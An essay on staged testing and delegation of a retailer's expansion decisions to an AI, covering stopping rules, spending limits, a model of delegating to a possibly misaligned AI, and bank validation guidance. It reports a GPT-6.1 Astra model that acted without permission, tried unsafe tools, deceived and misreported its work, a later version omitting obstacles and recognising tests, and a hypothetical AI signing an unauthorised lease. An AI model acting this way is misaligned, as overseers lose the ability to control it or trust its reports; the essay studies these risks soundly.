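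| 2. Sealed forecasts | Evidence score of 20 against the managers | Reject at 0.2 or after 400 forecasts | Reset the score to 1 |
| 3. Shadow running | 80 live proposals in a row without a serious fault | End the attempt at the first serious fault, and allow three attempts | Reset the count to zero |
| 4. Random draws between store sites | Success rate no more than 10 points below the managers' | Five planned looks at the data | Keep old results only if both versions choose the same site in 95% of towns |
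| 5. Authority over entries below €2 million | Every commitment within the limit, and total losses below €5 million | Withdraw authority if either condition fails | Return decisions to the managers until it passes stages 1 to 4 |

The stopping rules matter because a retailer that keeps checking the results will eventually see a lucky streak. If it applies an ordinary 5% test at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first pass, a system with no edge has about a 17% chance of passing. In the backtest, trying one version after another creates the same problem. Requiring each of five versions to pass at the 1% level keeps the total chance of a false pass to 5% or less.

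For sealed forecasts, the retailer can use a score that it may check as often as it likes. The score starts at 1. Whenever a question resolves, the retailer multiplies the score by the AI's probability for what happened, divided by the managers' probability. Say the AI gave a Polish permit an 80% chance of arriving on time and the managers gave it 60%. The score rises by a third if the permit arrives on time (0.8 / 0.6) and halves if it doesn't (0.2 / 0.4).

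If the managers' probabilities are right, the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, and it has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the AI's probabilities are right, the score has at most a 1-in-5 chance of ever falling to 0.2. If the managers' forecasts are always 60% and the AI's are always 70%, and the AI is correct, it needs roughly 140 forecasts to pass. That is less than a year's supply if the retailer asks five questions about each of 40 countries. The rule requires questions that resolve for separate reasons, so if one new wage law settles ten of them, the retailer should count those ten as one.

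Shadow running checks for serious faults, such as reading rents in the wrong currency or spending more than the imaginary budget. Stopping the test at the first fault can't produce a false pass, but restarting it afterwards can. A system with a 5% fault rate has about a 5% chance of getting through 59 clean cases. With three attempts, that chance rises to 14%. Requiring 80 clean cases in each attempt brings it below 5%.

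At the fourth stage, the criterion is based on how the AI's sites compare with the managers'. To show that the AI's sites are better, the retailer would need the 610 or so evenly drawn disagreements worked out earlier. It would need about 150 to show only that they are no more than 10 points worse, and that weaker result may be enough if the AI also saves months of work. If the retailer tests the results at five planned points, each at the 1% level, the trial might have to run to about 250 disagreements, though a good system would often pass sooner.

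The loss limit at the fifth stage protects the retailer's money but is a poor test of skill. If each failed entry costs €1 million, a system that succeeds 60% of the time has a 56% chance of reaching the €5 million limit within 12 entries, compared with 81% for a system that succeeds half the time. So the retailer will often withdraw authority from a good system, and it should decide beforehand whether it can accept that.

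New versions are the scheme's biggest practical problem. The first four stages could take two or three years, longer than most versions last. The retailer can ask the vendor to keep the tested version available, but may then be using a worse system than its competitors. It can save time by running the second and third stages at once. After a narrow repair, it may need to rerun only the tests that the repair could affect.

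### The step that no stage proves

A system could pass all five stages and still be bad at large market entries, because the first four barely test its judgment of politics, partners or rivals. The fifth covers new countries, but only with a trial store or two, which a large competitor may not bother to fight. More data on small choices can't show whether the system would handle a large entry well.

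Raising the spending limit gradually would help somewhat. The retailer could check whether success with store sites predicted success with €2 million entries before it allowed €5 million ones. But each step up leaves fewer decisions to learn from, and the largest may come once a decade. For those, the retailer has to rely on an argument about why the skill should carry over, and the board should not treat that argument as a track record. The limit must also apply to the total committed to each country. Otherwise the AI could make ten €2 million investments in Vietnam and complete a large entry that nobody approved.

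Gans (2025), in *AI as Strategist*, makes a theoretical case for letting an AI's authority grow as it demonstrates its effectiveness. In his model, formal control adds most when people disagree with the strategist. Where data are plentiful, they may follow an AI's advice without being ordered to. The retailer's managers might therefore accept the AI's store sites anyway, while formal authority would make far more difference in choosing countries, where the AI's record is weakest. Gans assumes that AI is better at data-rich decisions and calls the paper a thought experiment, so it isn't evidence that any real system deserves authority.

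### Judging well and staying within limits

Even an excellent strategist can exceed its authority. Suppose the retailer lets an AI choose sites in Poland, and the AI finds a bargain in Prague and signs the lease. The store may do very well, which would improve the AI's record of judgment, but the retailer would have learned that the limits it set didn't constrain the AI.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a model can have one of these two properties without the other. OpenAI designed it to handle more complex tasks without human help, but confirmed in September 2026 that it would not release it (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* summarises accounts of the tests from the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, and the *Wall Street Journal*. The model pushed ahead with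 tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor, and at times misreported what it had or had not done.

Yet Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had improved at complex tasks and was less likely to stop before finishing them. Persistence helps an agent finish its work, but it may also lead it to keep going after a refusal. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain describing a trade-off. An AI would be useless if it asked the retailer's managers about every invoice, and dangerous if it never asked them.

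The case also supports strict rules for new versions, because a customer who assumed that GPT-6.1 would be at least as obedient as the previous version would have been wrong. Only weeks earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had introduced that previous version as the company's most aligned model. In a test of whether models facing difficult or impossible tasks would exceed their scope, GPT-6 Astra went beyond the authorised target in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards. These are OpenAI's own figures, and it has not published a matching figure for GPT-6.1.

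OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests. Incomplete reports are a particular problem for delegation, because the retailer's managers may rely on them to decide whether to intervene.

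The retailer should therefore test obedience separately, for example by giving the AI a task that it can finish only by overspending. It should also enforce its limits through software. A bank account that rejects payments above €2 million works even if the AI is disobedient, but no similar control can make the AI choose good markets.

### Delegating to an AI that might be hostile

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) studies how much to delegate to an AI whose aims are unknown. In the model, a designer decides whether to take a risky action, such as giving a medical treatment, in each of many cases. Each success gains 1, each failure loses 1, and doing nothing gives 0. The designer knows the success rate in each group of cases but not which individual cases would succeed. The AI can learn more from the information it receives. It is either aligned and tries to maximize the designer's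 payoff, or misaligned and tries to minimize it.

The designer can set how many cases in each group get the treatment and restrict the information the AI can use to pick those cases. The designer then weighs the best possible result against the worst.

For the retailer, the action could be opening a store. Suppose a group contains 90 towns, and stores would succeed in 40 of them. If an AI with full information is told to open 40 stores, an aligned one picks all the successes and gains 40, while a misaligned one picks 40 failures and loses 40. If the retailer puts a weight of 5/8 on the worst case and 3/8 on the best, the order is worth −10, so it should open no stores. A smaller quota would still have a negative value, because each store removed reduces the possible gain and the possible loss equally. A spending limit alone has the same weakness.

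Restricting the AI's information can make delegating to it more valuable. Suppose the information can identify towns where a store is certain to succeed but can never show that a town's chance of success is below one-third. The retailer now orders 15 stores. An aligned AI can still pick 15 successes. The worst a misaligned AI can do is pick 15 towns with a one-third chance each, which gives five successes and ten failures on average, a net loss of 5. The arrangement is now worth 2.5 (3/8 × 15 − 5/8 × 5), so delegating is worthwhile.

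The best restriction treats evidence of success and evidence of failure differently because they have different uses. When most stores would fail, the sensible default is to open none, and an aligned AI's job is to find the exceptions. It needs evidence that can reveal clear successes, while evidence that singles out the worst towns mainly helps a misaligned AI choose where to open stores that will fail. When most stores would succeed, the default is to open everywhere, and the AI's job is to find towns to skip. The retailer should then allow conclusive evidence of failure but limit evidence of success, so that a misaligned AI can't pick out the best towns and skip them.

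Fudenberg and Liang also show that the first groups to delegate are those with success rates closest to 50%, where the default choice is least certain. Their example has three groups, with success rates of 44%, 70% and 10%. As the designer becomes more cautious and puts more weight on the worst case, it stops relying on the AI for the 10% group when that weight passes about 0.56, for the 70% group at about 0.71 and for the 44% group at about 0.90, by the model's formulas. Restricting information protects the 10% group least, because the guaranteed minimum chance of success can't exceed the group's average. If a failure does more harm than a success does good, the reference point moves from 50% to *L* / (*G* + *L*), the same threshold as before.

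The model makes the strong assumption that each group's success rate is already known, and it doesn't use the AI's own track record. The decision happens once, so the designer never learns from results, a problem Fudenberg and Liang leave to future work. The retailer may know the success rates of Polish store sites well, but ten successes in 20 country entries are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 27% to 73%, and the managers had selected those entries. The retailer would struggle even to identify which kinds of country have success rates closest to 50%.

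The model also assumes that the AI knows exactly how its information relates to success, so it covers a hostile AI but not one with bad judgment. Restricting information is harder in practice, since an AI that can search the web may find what the retailer withheld. Still, the results give the retailer a reason to set the number of stores itself. If it instead asked the AI for probabilities of success and opened a store wherever the estimate exceeded 50%, a misaligned AI could also control how many stores the retailer opened.

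### Rules from banks and hospitals

Banks have long had to decide when to trust a model. In April 2026, American supervisors replaced their 2011 guidance with a new version, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which describes validation as a check on whether a model performs as expected and where its limits lie. Validators examine the model's design and assumptions, compare its outputs with real outcomes (called outcomes analysis, which can include backtests), and keep monitoring it as conditions change.

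Several of the supervisors' principles apply directly to the retailer. Scrutiny should increase with a model's materiality, which depends on its purpose and on how much its output affects the business. A bank should consider further analysis before using a model beyond its original purpose, as the retailer should before moving its AI from choosing store sites to choosing countries. The supervisors also recommend "effective challenge", meaning criticism from independent experts with enough influence to get changes made, so the retailer's critics should not report to the executive who bought the AI. A model still needs validation if its vendor refuses to reveal the code.

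Outcomes analysis is much harder to apply to a record that gains only four entries a year. The guidance also sets no pass mark for the retailer to use. According to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, the guidance contains no enforceable standards and should be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, the kinds of system the retailer is considering, because they are new and changing quickly. The agencies plan to ask for public comments on how banks use them.

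Medicine offers a better model for the order of tests. A cautious hospital tests an AI on old cases, runs it silently on new ones, lets clinicians see its advice, and then measures in a randomised trial whether the advice helps. The retailer can copy this sequence, including the new silent trial the Toronto team ran after repairing its kidney model. But that team had hundreds of scans within months, and a doctor still made the final decision, whereas in the retailer's fifth stage nobody reviews an entry before the AI commits the money.

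### Delegating now or waiting for better tests

Some people would keep strategic decisions with humans until better tests exist. Greenblatt and Stastny, for example, would delegate other work first and accept some delay. Large mistakes may be impossible to undo, and a company can always delegate later. OpenAI's decision shows that even a leading developer can hold back a model shortly before its planned release. CNA also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development so safety measures can keep up, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk endorsed this.

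Others expect competition to force companies to defer to AI earlier, as it did with trading algorithms. If a rival's AI can approve a lease in a day and the retailer's managers need six weeks, the rival will get the best sites. Customers won't wait for the retailer to finish its trial. Even an executive who doubts the AI's judgment may conclude that slow decisions are costing the company too much.

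The competitive argument is convincing for store sites, where speed matters and the retailer can test the AI fairly quickly. It is weaker for countries, because the retailer can usually still enter Vietnam a year later, and a rival that enters sooner may be making a mistake. The retailer therefore has good reason to delegate many site choices to the AI while its managers continue to choose the countries.

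That division is worth revisiting only if the retailer keeps collecting sealed forecasts and shadow decisions, because without them it will know no more in five years than it does now. If an emergency forces it to use the AI sooner, the bank guidance offers a sensible approach to using a model before validation is complete, which is to tell the people affected about its limitations, restrict its use and monitor it more closely. For the retailer, that could mean letting the AI reserve a site in Hanoi for a small deposit while the managers decide whether to enter Vietnam.
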